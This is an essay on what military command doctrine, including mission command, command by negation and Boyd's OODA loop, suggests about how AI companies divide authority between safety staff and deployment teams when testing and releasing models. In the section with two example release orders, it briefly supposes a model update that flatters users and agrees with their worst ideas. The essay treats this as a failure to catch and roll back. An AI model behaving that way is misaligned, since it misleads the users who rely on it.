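# Central control, delegated initiative and the OODA loop: what military staff doctrine suggests for oversight and planning at AI developers

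## Line, staff and the OODA loop: the basic ideas

Command and control is the military term for how commanders make decisions, how orders and reports travel, and how much commanders leave to their subordinates. Soldiers have argued for centuries about how much to delegate. A general who decides everything can keep the whole force moving together, but has to rely on late and second-hand news. Junior officers can see the ground and act faster, though they will sometimes make choices that headquarters would never have made. Modern armed forces publish their answers in manuals, and their best-known argument for speed is the OODA loop, which describes decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

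Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ some people to build and release models and others to find out whether those models are dangerous. They have to decide how much say each group gets. Armies face a version of the same problem, so military manuals may offer useful advice. No published work seems to make the comparison in full, so every step from an army to an AI company is an inference that needs its own argument.

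### Line and staff

The line of an organisation consists of the people who command or carry out its main work. The staff support a decision-maker by informing, advising, planning and checking, but do not command the line in their own right.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) opens with a fictional story that shows the difference between line and staff. Major Gustafson, a regiment's new intelligence officer, brings pages of printouts to his first briefing and starts with the expected rainfall. The colonel cuts him off because he wants to know whether the helicopters can fly and whether his tanks will get stuck in the mud. Gustafson is a staff officer. He may know more about the weather and the enemy than anyone else in the tent, but he cannot order a tank to move. The colonel is a line officer, as are the battalion commanders below him and the lieutenants below them. Staff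 officers have no authority of their own, though a commander may lend them some.

Suppose that testers at an AI company find that a new model can write working attacks on common software. Their manager takes the result to the executive in charge of the launch, explains what it means and recommends a delay, and the executive decides. The testers and their manager are safety staff, employees whose job is to find, assess and reduce the risks of the company's models. The engineers who trained the model and the deployment team, who are responsible for putting it into use, are line. "Staff" describes a relation to the main work, not a rank, so the manager can still command the testers. *Line–and–Staff Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry on company structure, states that the head of an advisory department has ordinary line authority over that department's own employees.

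### Who decides, who knows, and whom the advisers answer to

Asking whether an organisation is centralised involves at least three separate questions: who decides, who holds the information, and whom the advisers answer to.

Later in the Marine Corps' story, a battalion commander watches his platoons as symbols on a screen and orders one up a valley that looks like a perfect route. The lieutenant there can see that thorn bushes fill the valley, and her troops have already found a better way 200 yards on. The commander is deciding centrally without the local knowledge that matters. Then a helicopter pilot spots an enemy column where there should be none. He skips the normal reporting channel, lands beside a company commander he happens to know and tells him directly. Marine officers wrote this story to make delegation look good, so it proves nothing about whether delegation works, but it does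 show that information and authority can travel by different routes.

Who advisers report to is also separate from who has the right to decide. A person's reporting line is the chain of people who direct, appraise, pay and can dismiss them. For example, a product head might have the final say over a launch and be advised by someone from a central safety team that reports to the chief executive. The product head can ignore the adviser but cannot cut the adviser's bonus for bringing bad news. If the adviser came from the product head's own department instead, the product head would have the same right to decide, but the advice might well be softer. Conversely, a chief executive might reserve every launch decision but hear about risks only from safety engineers who work for the product heads. Decisions in that company are formally centralised, but the product heads control what the chief executive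 learns about risks.

Armies have a practice that similarly separates observing from deciding. The U.S. Marine Corps uses the term "directed telescope" for a trusted observer whom a senior commander sends to watch selected events and report directly back. The local commander still makes the decisions, and the senior commander gets information that nobody in between has filtered, but subordinates may feel spied on.

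Delegation can mean passing power down to line managers or sharing it with people who are not managers, a distinction Mintzberg (1980) draws in *Structure in fives*. A company that lets product heads approve their own launches has passed power down, while one that lets its testers block a launch has done something closer to sharing it. Calling both companies decentralised hides an important difference between them.

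In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) use a similar list to describe any approach to military command: how it allocates decision rights, who interacts with whom, and how information spreads. Their list does not include reporting lines as such. They concede that drawing the three as independent axes is "something of a distortion", because decision rights affect who interacts with whom, and both affect who knows what. So a company can choose each setting separately, but should expect a change in one to affect the others.

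Some experimental evidence supports treating information as a separate setting. *C2 Approaches* (Alberts, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) analysed simulated teams that had to solve a puzzle from scattered facts, and compared two rules for sharing those facts under each way of organising a team. Teams whose members could only post to shared websites always ended up with less information than the design called for. When members could also send facts to each other directly, they almost always ended up with more, so under either rule the organisation chart would have been a misleading guide to how much information a team had.

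Alberts and colleagues also found that balanced arrangements, in which contact and information keep pace with decision rights, scored more than twice as well as unbalanced ones. Part of that gap comes from their definition of "balanced", because they drew the line for it through the positions that had scored best.

### The OODA loop, mission command and doctrine

John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, developed the OODA loop in the 1970s. In the Marine Corps' version, people in a conflict observe (take in information about themselves, their surroundings and the enemy), orient (work out what it means), decide, and act, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. Whoever completes the loop faster, even slightly, leaves the opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Speed matters relative to the enemy, and the Marine Corps accepts that patience is sometimes the right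 choice. Since every commander in a force runs their own loop, and those nearest the action usually run the shortest ones, the model also supports letting them decide. Boyd's full argument covers more than speed, but speed is what most people took from it. The emphasis on speed is still current. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve writes that constant observation and deadlier weapons "compress decision time".

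Mission command turns this preference into a way of giving orders. Superiors state the purpose and limits of a task, and subordinates choose how to do it. Under the opposite method, detailed control, superiors prescribe the actions and subordinates seek approval to depart from them. The U.S. Marine Corps presents these as two responses to uncertainty. Commanders using detailed control try to get more certainty by pulling information up to the top, while those using mission command try to need less certainty. The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, keeps the delegated decisions consistent with each other. In the story, the company commander who hears about the enemy column drops the original plan within minutes because it no longer serves the purpose, which is still to find the main enemy force and destroy it. In practice, commanders mix the two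 methods, and the Marine Corps accepts detailed control for some procedural and technical tasks.

All of this is doctrine, meaning official guidance on how forces should operate. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines it as fundamental principles, with supporting tactics and procedures, that are "authoritative" but need judgment in use. The Army says operations, experiments and training have validated its doctrine. That experience is some evidence, but much weaker than a controlled comparison, because nobody can refight a campaign with the orders coming from the top instead. The Army has also issued 22 editions of its main operations manual since 1905, about one every five years, which suggests that it doesn't consider the contents settled. It even opens one chapter with a remark by the historian Michael Howard, who was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine armed forces are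 working on, they have it wrong. Howard thought it mattered more whether they could get it right quickly when the moment arrived.

Doctrine also does not describe what soldiers actually do. In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) study the U.S. forces of 1989 to 1993 and score doctrine and practice separately, which makes sense only if the two can differ. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command dates from 2012, and *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) announced a revision that drew on lessons since then. Soon afterwards two retired Army colonels, Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, argued in War Room, a publication of the U.S. Army War College, that new wording might not be enough. They had reviewed 52 student research projects on mission command and found that a recurring obstacle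 was bureaucracy in garrison, meaning at the home base. They write that leaders in the field have to delegate because their units are spread over kilometres, but that in garrison, where everyone is close by and careers are at stake, leaders respond to each mishap with another checklist and another layer of approval.

An AI company seems much more like a garrison than a battlefield, and the garrison is where the Army has the most trouble practising mission command.

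### From training to release

The table outlines the life of a model to show where safety staff could matter. Companies differ in the details, and the stages overlap in practice, since testing starts during training and continues after release. The safety framework in the table is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and decisions they call for.

| Stage | What the company does | What safety staff can do |
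|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers train the model on large amounts of data, then train it further to follow instructions | Inform, by testing early versions; stop a run only through a senior executive or a rule that binds one |
| Evaluation | Testers measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as attacking software | Inform, through the results; delay, if the company will not go ahead until the tests finish |
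| Internal use | Employees, and AI agents working for them, use the model inside the company | Inform; delay or stop, but only if internal use needs an approval of its own |
| Release | The deployment team opens the model to customers, sometimes a few at a time | Inform; delay or stop, if the safety framework makes safeguards a condition |
| Monitoring | The company watches for misuse and failures | Inform; stop, if they have the right to restrict or withdraw the model |

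Informing is ordinary staff work, but to delay or stop anything, safety staff need some delegated line authority or a written rule that the line must follow. Because internal use comes before release, a company whose only real check is at release has no check on what the model does in-house.

### When a military lesson carries over

Armies describe a trade-off between central control and delegation. The same trade-off should govern how safety staff are positioned relative to deployment teams only as far as armies and AI developers are alike in information, interests, time pressure and the consequences of error.

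The case for letting a lieutenant decide is that she can see the ground in front of her. Alberts and Hayes argue more generally that an organisation can spread decision rights further when more of its people know the situation well, while slow-changing problems suit central decisions. A deployment team does see some things first, such as what customers want from a model and what they do with it. But evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon tends to come from specialised tests, which another team may run. In that case, the argument for letting the person on the spot decide applies to the tester at least as much as to the product head.

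Mission command also assumes that subordinates share the commander's goals and differ only over how to reach them, which companies cannot take for granted. A deployment team whose promotions depend on launching has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and a safety team that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for launches has a reason to delay them. Alberts and Hayes classify problems by how fast they change, how familiar they are and how well informed the decision-makers are, but their scheme leaves out conflicting interests. They do address such conflicts when discussing coalitions, whose members have somewhat different goals, and a coalition may be a better model of an AI company than a single army.

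It is harder to judge how far the military's time pressure applies to AI developers. Speed matters in war because the enemy is acting in the meantime. An AI developer also faces pressure from commercial rivals and, once a model is available, from attackers. But a dangerous capability in a model that nobody is running does not change while testers study it. The U.S. Marine Corps sees a place for slower, analytical decisions when time is not critical, when someone will have to justify the choice, or when the problem is new. That description fits the first release of a new model rather well, but not an attack in progress on a running system.

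The Marine Corps tells leaders to avoid a "zero-defects" mentality and to prefer an acceptable plan now over a perfect one later. It takes mistakes seriously, because mistakes in war kill people, but its advice relies on leaders being able to correct most of them on the next turn of the loop. AI developers can also correct some mistakes, for example by withdrawing a bad chatbot update. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and no later decision will get them back.

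## How mission command delegates decisions

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought a commander could plan how to mobilise and assemble an army, but not much beyond that. Each major encounter with the enemy created a new situation, and someone on the spot had to decide how to respond. So Moltke gave subordinates the main objective and left the tactics to them. He thought commanders who kept intervening gained very little, because they took over other people's jobs and ended up with more work than they could do. The method became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics", and the Germans wrote it into their field regulations in 1888.

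The U.S. Army had a rule similar to mission command by 1905, according to *ADP 6-0* (2019), its main manual on the subject. Army regulations of that year told officers that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". They warned against detailed instructions when orders take so long to arrive that things may have changed, or when the person writing them cannot foresee the circumstances. Only part of this case for delegation seems to apply to an AI company. An executive can reach a deployment team in seconds, so orders are seldom out of date when they arrive, but the circumstances are often hard to foresee because nobody knows exactly how a new model will behave with millions of users.

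The U.S. services adopted the modern version of mission command at different times. The Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996) is still current, and the Corps' newer *MAGTF Command and Control* (2023) covers the working procedures of commanders and their staffs. The Army took up the term "mission command" in 2012, and its 2019 manual still appears to be the latest edition. *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (Stenson, 2026) introduces a newer Army doctrine note on the narrower subject of command posts. The Air Force adopted mission command last, in 2021, and its newest manual on the subject is *Command and Control* (2025).

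### From intent to report

The method can be described in six steps. First, the commander states the intent in a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write it themselves. Field Marshal William Slim let others write the rest of his orders throughout the Second World War, but he always drafted the intention. *Creating Effective Command and Control*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual, explains that a clear intent stops people from carrying out a task that events have made obsolete.

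A commander's intent can be very short. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb had seven helicopters on the U.S. east coast and an order to "go help Americans". According to the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), his crews flew rescue and medical missions for a week without asking for further guidance. That was enough because everyone could see what helping meant. An instruction to "release the model safely" gives much less guidance, because two sensible people could read it as opposite instructions.

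The commander then sets the task and its limits. In the 1991 Gulf War, Brigadier General Lee Downer commanded a wing of American aircraft in Turkey, away from the main air force. His headquarters gave him three tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down Iraqi troops near the Turkish border, and attack weapons facilities in the north. It kept authority over his plans and could still assign him particular missions. Clear limits guard against two problems that the U.S. Air Force warns about. Subordinates with too little authority may be tempted to exceed it, and those with too much may act without coordination.

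The subordinate then makes the plan, which keeps a distant headquarters from deciding details it cannot see. Downer's wing planned its attacks four to seven days ahead, let mission commanders assemble their own groups of aircraft, and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day.

Before anyone acts, the subordinate explains the plan to the superior in a back-brief. An early written example is in the letters between Ulysses Grant and William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the South's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within a week that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, so Grant could tell that Sherman understood how his job fitted into the whole campaign. A back-brief catches misunderstandings while they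 are still easy to fix. It is probably the simplest step for an AI company to copy, since it takes little more than a meeting.

In the fifth step, action, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then change it within the intent. The U.S. Army tells them to consult their commander first if there is time, and to consider whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, so that the force doesn't stand still waiting for orders. When high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily in July 1943, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The Army chose this example because it ended well, so it does not show how often such initiative fails.

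Finally, subordinates report what they have changed, so that the commander can adjust everyone else's work and neighbouring units don't rely on an outdated plan. The commander must also check subordinates' work. In Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so an executive who followed the same rule could not blame a release team for a decision delegated to it.

### Where the manuals prefer detailed control

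The U.S. Marine Corps places mission command and detailed control at opposite ends of a spectrum. Where a commander should work between them depends on the task, the enemy and, perhaps most of all, the quality of the people. The Marines lean strongly towards mission command for running a battle, but accept detailed control for procedural and technical work such as air traffic control and aiming a weapons system. Their manual doesn't explain at length why these tasks differ. A plausible reason is that one person's improvisation can kill someone who couldn't have seen it coming, for example when a pilot takes a shortcut through another aircraft's approach path.

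The Army adds coordination to the list. Several units crossing a river together need tight control, while a unit chasing a retreating enemy needs much less. A single operation can need both. In an air assault, the flight and landing call for precise timing, but the fighting afterwards does not. The Army also tells commanders to consider how risky the operation is, how clear the law and ethics are, and how much they trust their subordinates.

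The U.S. Air Force treats nuclear operations, along with certain cyber and space operations, as exceptions to mission command. Delegation means tolerating some mistakes, which a nuclear force cannot do. Commanders may also make decisions themselves when a mistake could have strategic consequences, or when subordinates don't know enough to decide well.

But habits that suit one task can be disastrous in another. Strategic Air Command controlled America's nuclear bombers and also the B-52s that bombed North Vietnam in Operation Linebacker II in 1972. Its headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the missions as if they were nuclear ones. It sent bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, barred crews from evasive manoeuvres on their bombing runs, and prescribed how steeply to turn afterwards. Crews knew that these rules were contributing to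 losses, but headquarters would not listen. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The Air Force now thinks that planners closer to the war might have saved aircraft and lives.

For an AI developer, this suggests sorting decisions by type and choosing a level of control for each, rather than one level for the whole company. Protecting a model's weights and running a fixed set of tests before release look like procedural work, where a missed step can do harm and improvisation adds little. Interpreting a strange test result looks much more like judgment. A company that writes a checklist for interpreting results because checklists worked well for procedural tasks could repeat Strategic Air Command's mistake.

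### Command by negation and the Air Force formula

The U.S. Navy uses a hybrid called command by negation. A commander may face aircraft, missiles and submarines at once, and cannot approve every response in time. So the commander puts a subordinate in charge of each kind of threat. These subordinates report what they are about to do, then do it unless the commander says no. The U.S. Army asks soldiers to work this way as far as possible.

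Under command by negation, subordinates may go ahead if they get no answer, whereas an ordinary approval process makes them wait for one, and the delay can do harm. In March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihac, in Bosnia, came under heavy artillery fire and asked for air support. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes, but they needed approval from a United Nations representative to attack. He spent several hours looking for a political solution, while many French soldiers were injured. By the time the approval came, around midnight, the weather was bad and the crews were struggling to find the targets again, so the mission was called off.

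Bihac is weaker evidence against approval rules than it first appears. The U.S. Air Force presents it as a case of someone holding on to authority for too long, and it seems right that the delay did harm. But the representative was also weighing how an air strike would affect the whole conflict, and no one could have undone the strike. The Air Force itself lists strategic risk among the reasons for keeping a decision at the top.

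Command by negation fairly clearly suits AI decisions when the superior is reading the reports and a late objection would still make a difference. A deployment team that wants to restrict a misbehaving model could report its plan and go ahead, because the company can lift the restriction an hour later. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the team should wait for explicit approval.

The Air Force has a different hybrid. According to Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023), its central principle for more than 45 years was "centralized control, decentralized execution". One senior officer decided how to use the aircraft across a whole region, and crews decided how to carry out their missions. The case for centralized control came from the Second World War, when commanders who divided aircraft into small groups wasted much of their value, because aircraft are scarce and can fly anywhere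 in a theatre of war.

In 2021 the Air Force changed the formula to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. A single air commander still sets priorities and carries overall responsibility, but distributed control lets that commander give subordinate commanders the authority to plan, direct and assess whole operations. The old formula left them mainly with execution. General George Kenney did something similar in the Southwest Pacific during the Second World War. Long distances and poor communications made close control impractical, so he assigned units and areas to task forces and let their commanders do the detailed planning.

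In its 2025 manual, the U.S. Air Force still calls centralised control through the regional headquarters "the preferred C2 method" (C2 means command and control). It generally recommends keeping authority at headquarters when communications work well and distributing it when an enemy may cut them. By that reasoning, an AI company has little need to delegate, because its communications nearly always work.

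Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, gives a reason for delegating that applies even when communications work. Galey, an Air Force major, argues that as more people share the same information, central decisions become less useful and their drawbacks grow. His main example is the Battle of Britain. The Royal Air Force gathered reports from radar stations and human observers and shared a common picture across its whole fighter force, but local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them.

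The Air Force manual treats good communications as a reason to centralise, while Galey treats them as a reason to delegate. Better information helps both the headquarters and the people below it, so it cannot by itself settle who should decide. The number of decisions seems to matter more. A headquarters that could see every German raid still had limited attention, and Moltke made the same complaint about commanders who interfere. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so senior executives can study each one closely. They could not do the same for every alert from a running system, so Galey's argument applies much better to those alerts.

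### Why armies praise it more than they practise it

Mission command depends on trust, a clear intent and capable subordinates, and it can fail when any of them is missing. Without trust, staff officers tend to add reports and controls to track everything. The U.S. Marine Corps observes that distrustful organisations drift towards detailed control. Without a clear intent, people using their initiative work towards different goals. They may also accept risks whose wider consequences they cannot see.

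Inexperience is harder to deal with. The Marine Corps advises closer direction for subordinates who lack motivation, experience or the willingness to take responsibility, whatever their age or rank. When a model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, no one at the company has experience with that danger, including the executives, so moving the decision up to them doesn't fix the problem, though involving the testers may help.

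Live video and shared maps create a different problem by letting senior officers watch a small fight as it happens. Galey describes a "persistent temptation to translate awareness into intervention". Blame makes the temptation stronger. The U.S. Air Force warns that commanders who have to answer for failures beyond their reasonable control will protect themselves by centralising. An AI company could easily start to centralise decisions in the same way if, after every embarrassing model release, it looked for the manager who had failed to approve something.

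Armies do not appear to have solved these problems. The Air Force admits that it praised decentralisation for decades while building much of its organisation around central control. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Payne complains in *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* that leaders at all levels mischaracterised the idea for seven years after the Army adopted the term. The Army caused some of the confusion itself. Stenson and Crisco explain that it had used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a set of staff functions and the supporting computer systems.

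None of this evidence measures how often commanders interfere. But most of it comes from admissions by supporters of mission command, who had little reason to exaggerate its failures, and it fits what Orsi and Mundell found about bureaucracy in garrison. A sceptic could argue that if commanders keep choosing central control in practice, perhaps it works better than the manuals suggest.

Defenders reply that the fault lies in how officers practice mission command. In Galey's view, officers have confused being able to observe with being obliged to decide. He also argues that central control became a habit because American forces spent decades fighting enemies who could not disrupt their communications, so it never did them harm, and that a stronger enemy would expose its weakness.

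This is plausible, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, because a defender can explain any failure by saying that the commander wasn't really practising mission command. It also concedes that central control may have worked tolerably well while communications were good. If so, the recent American record offers AI developers little support for delegating, since their communications are normally good. They would need other reasons, such as local knowledge or too many decisions for the people at the top.

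### The same release, ordered in two ways

Suppose that a company is about to update a model that customers already use. An executive using mission command might send the deployment team this invented order:

> We are releasing this update to give customers more reliable help with long coding tasks, without making the model easier to misuse. By the end of the month, we want every customer on the new version, no rise in harmful answers, and a tested way to restore the old version. You choose the order of customers, the pace and any fixes along the way. Don't start until the safety staff have finished the cyberattack and biology tests and told me and the head of safety the results. Don't switch off monitoring, loosen a safeguard or publish the weights; those decisions stay with me. Send us both your plan by Thursday. If something happens that this note doesn't cover, slow the release or restore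 the old version first, then tell us immediately.

Under detailed control, the order might look like this:

> At 09:00 on Monday, run the coding, cyberattack and biology tests on the final version. If it fails any of them, stop and send the results to the head of safety. If it passes, open it to 1% of customers at 10:00 on Tuesday. Check the rate of harmful answers every hour. If the rate stays below the limit in the test plan for 24 hours, ask me for written approval to go to 10%, and do the same again before going to 100%. If the rate reaches the limit, restore the old version within 15 minutes. Do not change any step without my written approval.

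The first order departs from Army doctrine in one important way. Soldiers who are in doubt should act, and under the Army's 1941 manual they would be criticized more harshly for inaction than for an error of judgment. Under the order, the team may act alone only to make things safer, and needs permission to take on more risk. This makes sense because a team that pauses an update usually loses a few days of sales, while a platoon that pauses under fire may be destroyed.

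Suppose that on Wednesday the new version starts flattering users and agreeing with their worst ideas, a problem that none of the tests measure. Under the first order, the team can restore the old version at once. Under the second, the rate of harmful answers may stay within the limit, and the team has to wait for written approval to act. But if harmful answers increase and the team would rather dismiss the increase as noise, the second order is safer because it sets a numerical limit. The first relies on the team wanting what the executive wants, which commercial pressure can undermine. An executive could reasonably send the first order with the second one's limit on harmful answers added.

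## The OODA loop as an argument for speed

John Boyd, a fighter pilot, talked about the OODA loop for nearly two decades before he drew it. He gave more than 1,500 briefings but published nothing formally in his lifetime, according to the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025). In his best-known briefing, "Patterns of Conflict" (1976), he treated victory as a matter of disrupting the enemy's decision cycle. The briefing influenced both the Marine Corps and the U.S. Army's plans for fighting in Europe. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an essay on the history of the term, reports that Boyd still described the loop as a simple sequence of four steps in 1989.

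Most people know that early version. Boyd's own drawing is more complicated and comes from "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a four-slide summary he produced in June 1995. The editors added the summary to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the collection of his briefings.

### What Boyd drew

In Boyd's drawing, observation leads to orientation, then decision, then action, with feedback running back to observation. He labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test", so a decision is a guess about what will work, which people check by acting on it.

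Orientation is the picture people form of what is going on. It draws on new information and on their culture, earlier experiences and genes. Two further arrows, labelled "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation straight to observation and to action, showing that people can act without an explicit decision. When a ball rolls into the road, for example, a driver brakes without weighing any options because experience has linked the ball to a child who may run after it. The same experience makes the driver look towards the gap between parked cars. *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out that the early loop closely resembled the plan-do-check-act cycle that factories use to improve quality, but that these arrows make the 1995 drawing very different from it.

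Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition), which his colleagues reconstructed from a 1980s briefing, calls orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes the other three. At an AI company, testers who believe that a model cannot carry out a long cyberattack could easily give it only short tasks, and then take the lack of long attacks as confirmation. Running the same short tests twice as fast would not correct their belief.

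### From speed to delegation

The argument for speed is that the faster side acts on fresher information and leaves the slower side responding to a situation that has already changed. The U.S. Marine Corps adds, in the *Command and Control Theory* chapter of its 1996 manual, that the slower side falls further behind with every cycle.

The next step in the argument concerns delay inside an organisation. News reaches a senior commander through other people, each of whom delays and distorts it a little, and the commander's orders then have to travel back down. Most of this delay disappears if the person who first sees a change can decide how to respond, so the organisation should delegate.

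A simple model gives a sense of how much delay might matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that the situation changes at random at an average rate *r*, that any change makes a decision obsolete, and that a decision takes time *T* from the first observation to the action. Then:

**Probability that the decision is out of date = 1 − exp(−*rT*)**

If the situation changes once every ten days on average, a decision that takes two days has an 18% chance of being out of date when people act on it. One that takes ten days has a 63% chance. If three managers must then approve the two-day decision in turn, and each takes two days, its chance of being out of date rises to 55%.

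But managers may also improve the decision. Suppose a team makes the right choice 60% of the time, and a two-day review would raise this to 80%. With one change every ten days, the review is worth the wait because it raises the chance of a decision that is both right and still current from 60% to about 66% (ignoring the time the team itself takes). With one change every two days, the review lowers that chance to about 29%. In general, a review that takes time *D* is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than exp(*rD*). The model treats all bad decisions as equally bad, which is a serious simplification when some are irreversible.

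Even if the delay is too long, delegation is only one way to shorten it. The Marine Corps chapter also lists having commanders see important events for themselves and relying on implicit communication, in which people who understand each other well need to say less. An AI company could similarly remove a layer of managers between its testers and its chief executive, which would speed up decisions while still leaving them to the chief executive.

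Boyd was most interested in implicit communication. He complained that the armed forces had responded to failures such as the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran by buying more sensors, computers and communications equipment. He wanted people with different skills to face a variety of situations together, until they trusted each other and formed similar pictures of events. Subordinates could then act quickly without working against their commander or each other. At an AI company, this would be a reason for the safety staff and the deployment team to practise withdrawing a model together before they have to do it for real.

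### Decision cycles as oscillators

A group of Australian defence researchers has built a mathematical version of the loop from the Kuramoto model, which physicists use for things that oscillate and influence each other, such as metronomes on a shared shelf. The researchers represent each person in an organisation as a clock hand that goes round once per decision. People would go round at different speeds on their own, but their contacts pull them towards a common rhythm. The strength of this pull is called coupling.

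*Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (Kalloniatis and Zuparic, 2015) models a contest between two such organisations. Members of each side try to keep in step with their colleagues while staying a chosen angle ahead of the rival. In the main example, Blue is a hierarchy of 21 people and Red is a randomly connected network of the same size. A hierarchy has few links and is hard to keep in step, so Blue's links are made 16 times as strong as Red's. Sixteen of the 21 people on each side face an opponent. Blue tries to get ahead, while Red, which is naturally slightly faster, only tries to stay level.

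If both sides stay internally in step, their approximation for Blue's lead reduces in this example to:

**d*α*/d*t* = *s* + *k*[sin(*φ* − *α*) − sin *α*]**

Here *α* is Blue's actual lead and *φ* is the lead it wants. The difference in natural speed, *s*, is negative (−0.048) because Red is faster. The constant *k*, about 0.305, measures how strongly the two sides respond to each other. The first sine represents Blue's push to get ahead, and the second represents Red's effort to catch up. The lead is steady when the right-hand side is zero.

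If neither side were naturally faster, Blue would get exactly half the lead it aimed for. Red's extra speed reduces this. If a full cycle is 360 degrees, Blue gets a lead of about 39 degrees when it aims for 90. Its largest lead is 57 degrees, roughly a sixth of a cycle, when it aims for 148. If it aims for 169, its lead falls to 28 degrees, and at 171 it can no longer hold a lead and periodically slips behind.

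So in this model, trying to be much faster than a rival can backfire. Part of this effect comes from the geometry of circles, where half a cycle ahead is the same position as half a cycle behind, so the pull forward weakens as Blue aims for that point. Real organisations may not work this way.

A second result seems more relevant to companies. Kalloniatis and Zuparic had both sides aim for the same lead and gradually made them respond more strongly to each other. The Red members who faced Blue stayed in step with their opponents but drifted away from the rest of Red, which eventually fell into disorder. A deployment team that reacts to every rival launch could similarly lose touch with its own company's testers. This is only an analogy, but a company that measured only how fast it released models could miss such a failure.

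*Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) added a neutral third group. The hierarchy could still get ahead of its better-connected rival, but only with tighter interaction, both internally and with the other groups. If the hierarchy tried to get too far ahead of the rival, it could fall behind the neutral group. The hierarchy could stay ahead of both groups under a fairly wide range of conditions, but the range in which the neutral group also stayed ahead of the rival was very narrow.

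These models did not include the combat that the decisions were meant to direct. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023) added combat in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* by making a force's effectiveness depend on how well its members keep in step and how far ahead of the enemy it is. In some simulations, a force taking losses focused more on getting ahead of the enemy, which could destroy its internal coordination and make its fighting power collapse. In others, a force with very tight internal coupling became what Ahern and colleagues call "introspective" and responded poorly to the enemy. A moderate amount of coupling worked best. Boyd had similarly warned that a command system that makes people look inward will disintegrate.

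*Stochastic Non-Linear Influence in Synchronisation Dynamics* (Gallant, Roberts and Kalloniatis, 2026) presents the newest model in this line, a simulation of 300 people who receive random nudges, mostly weak ones, from an outsider trying to change their pace. The outsider could bring the group along with a modest change of pace, but if the outsider went too fast, the group stayed in step at its own speed. Gallant and colleagues had social influence in mind, and an executive has stronger tools than nudges, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a chief executive demanded faster releases.

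None of this is evidence that faster decisions win. Ahern and colleagues build the assumption that a lead helps into their formula for combat. The models also cannot represent mistaken beliefs, although a perfectly coordinated group can still be wrong. They are useful for thinking about speed and coordination, but they leave out the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which is probably more important for safety staff.

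### Korea, large formations and wrong pictures

Boyd first developed the loop to explain air combat in the Korean War, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). American pilots in F-86 Sabres claimed to have shot down about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre they lost, although the MiG could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd attributed the Sabre's success to its bubble canopy, which let pilots see more, and its powered controls, which let them switch manoeuvres more quickly.

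This is weak support for a general theory. Later research reduced the claimed ratio considerably, and historians still disagree about the true figure. Many American pilots also had more training and experience than the Chinese and North Korean pilots they fought. Better pilots could therefore explain much of whatever advantage remains, and no experiment can show how much the canopies contributed.

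Even if Boyd was right about the Sabre, a dogfight is an unusual conflict because one person observes, orients, decides and acts within seconds. The British officer Jim Storr pointed out that an army division, with many thousands of soldiers, seems to need about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan it. If divisions followed the loop, each cycle would last at least 36 hours, but in the 1991 Gulf War they reacted much faster. Storr concluded that large forces observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions from time to time, rather than going round a loop.

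An AI developer looks more like the division than the pilot. Its engineers train one model while its testers examine another and its deployment team watches a third, so it is hard to say where one cycle ends and the next begins, or to calculate a single decision time for the whole company. It makes more sense to ask how long a particular decision takes, such as restricting a model after a warning.

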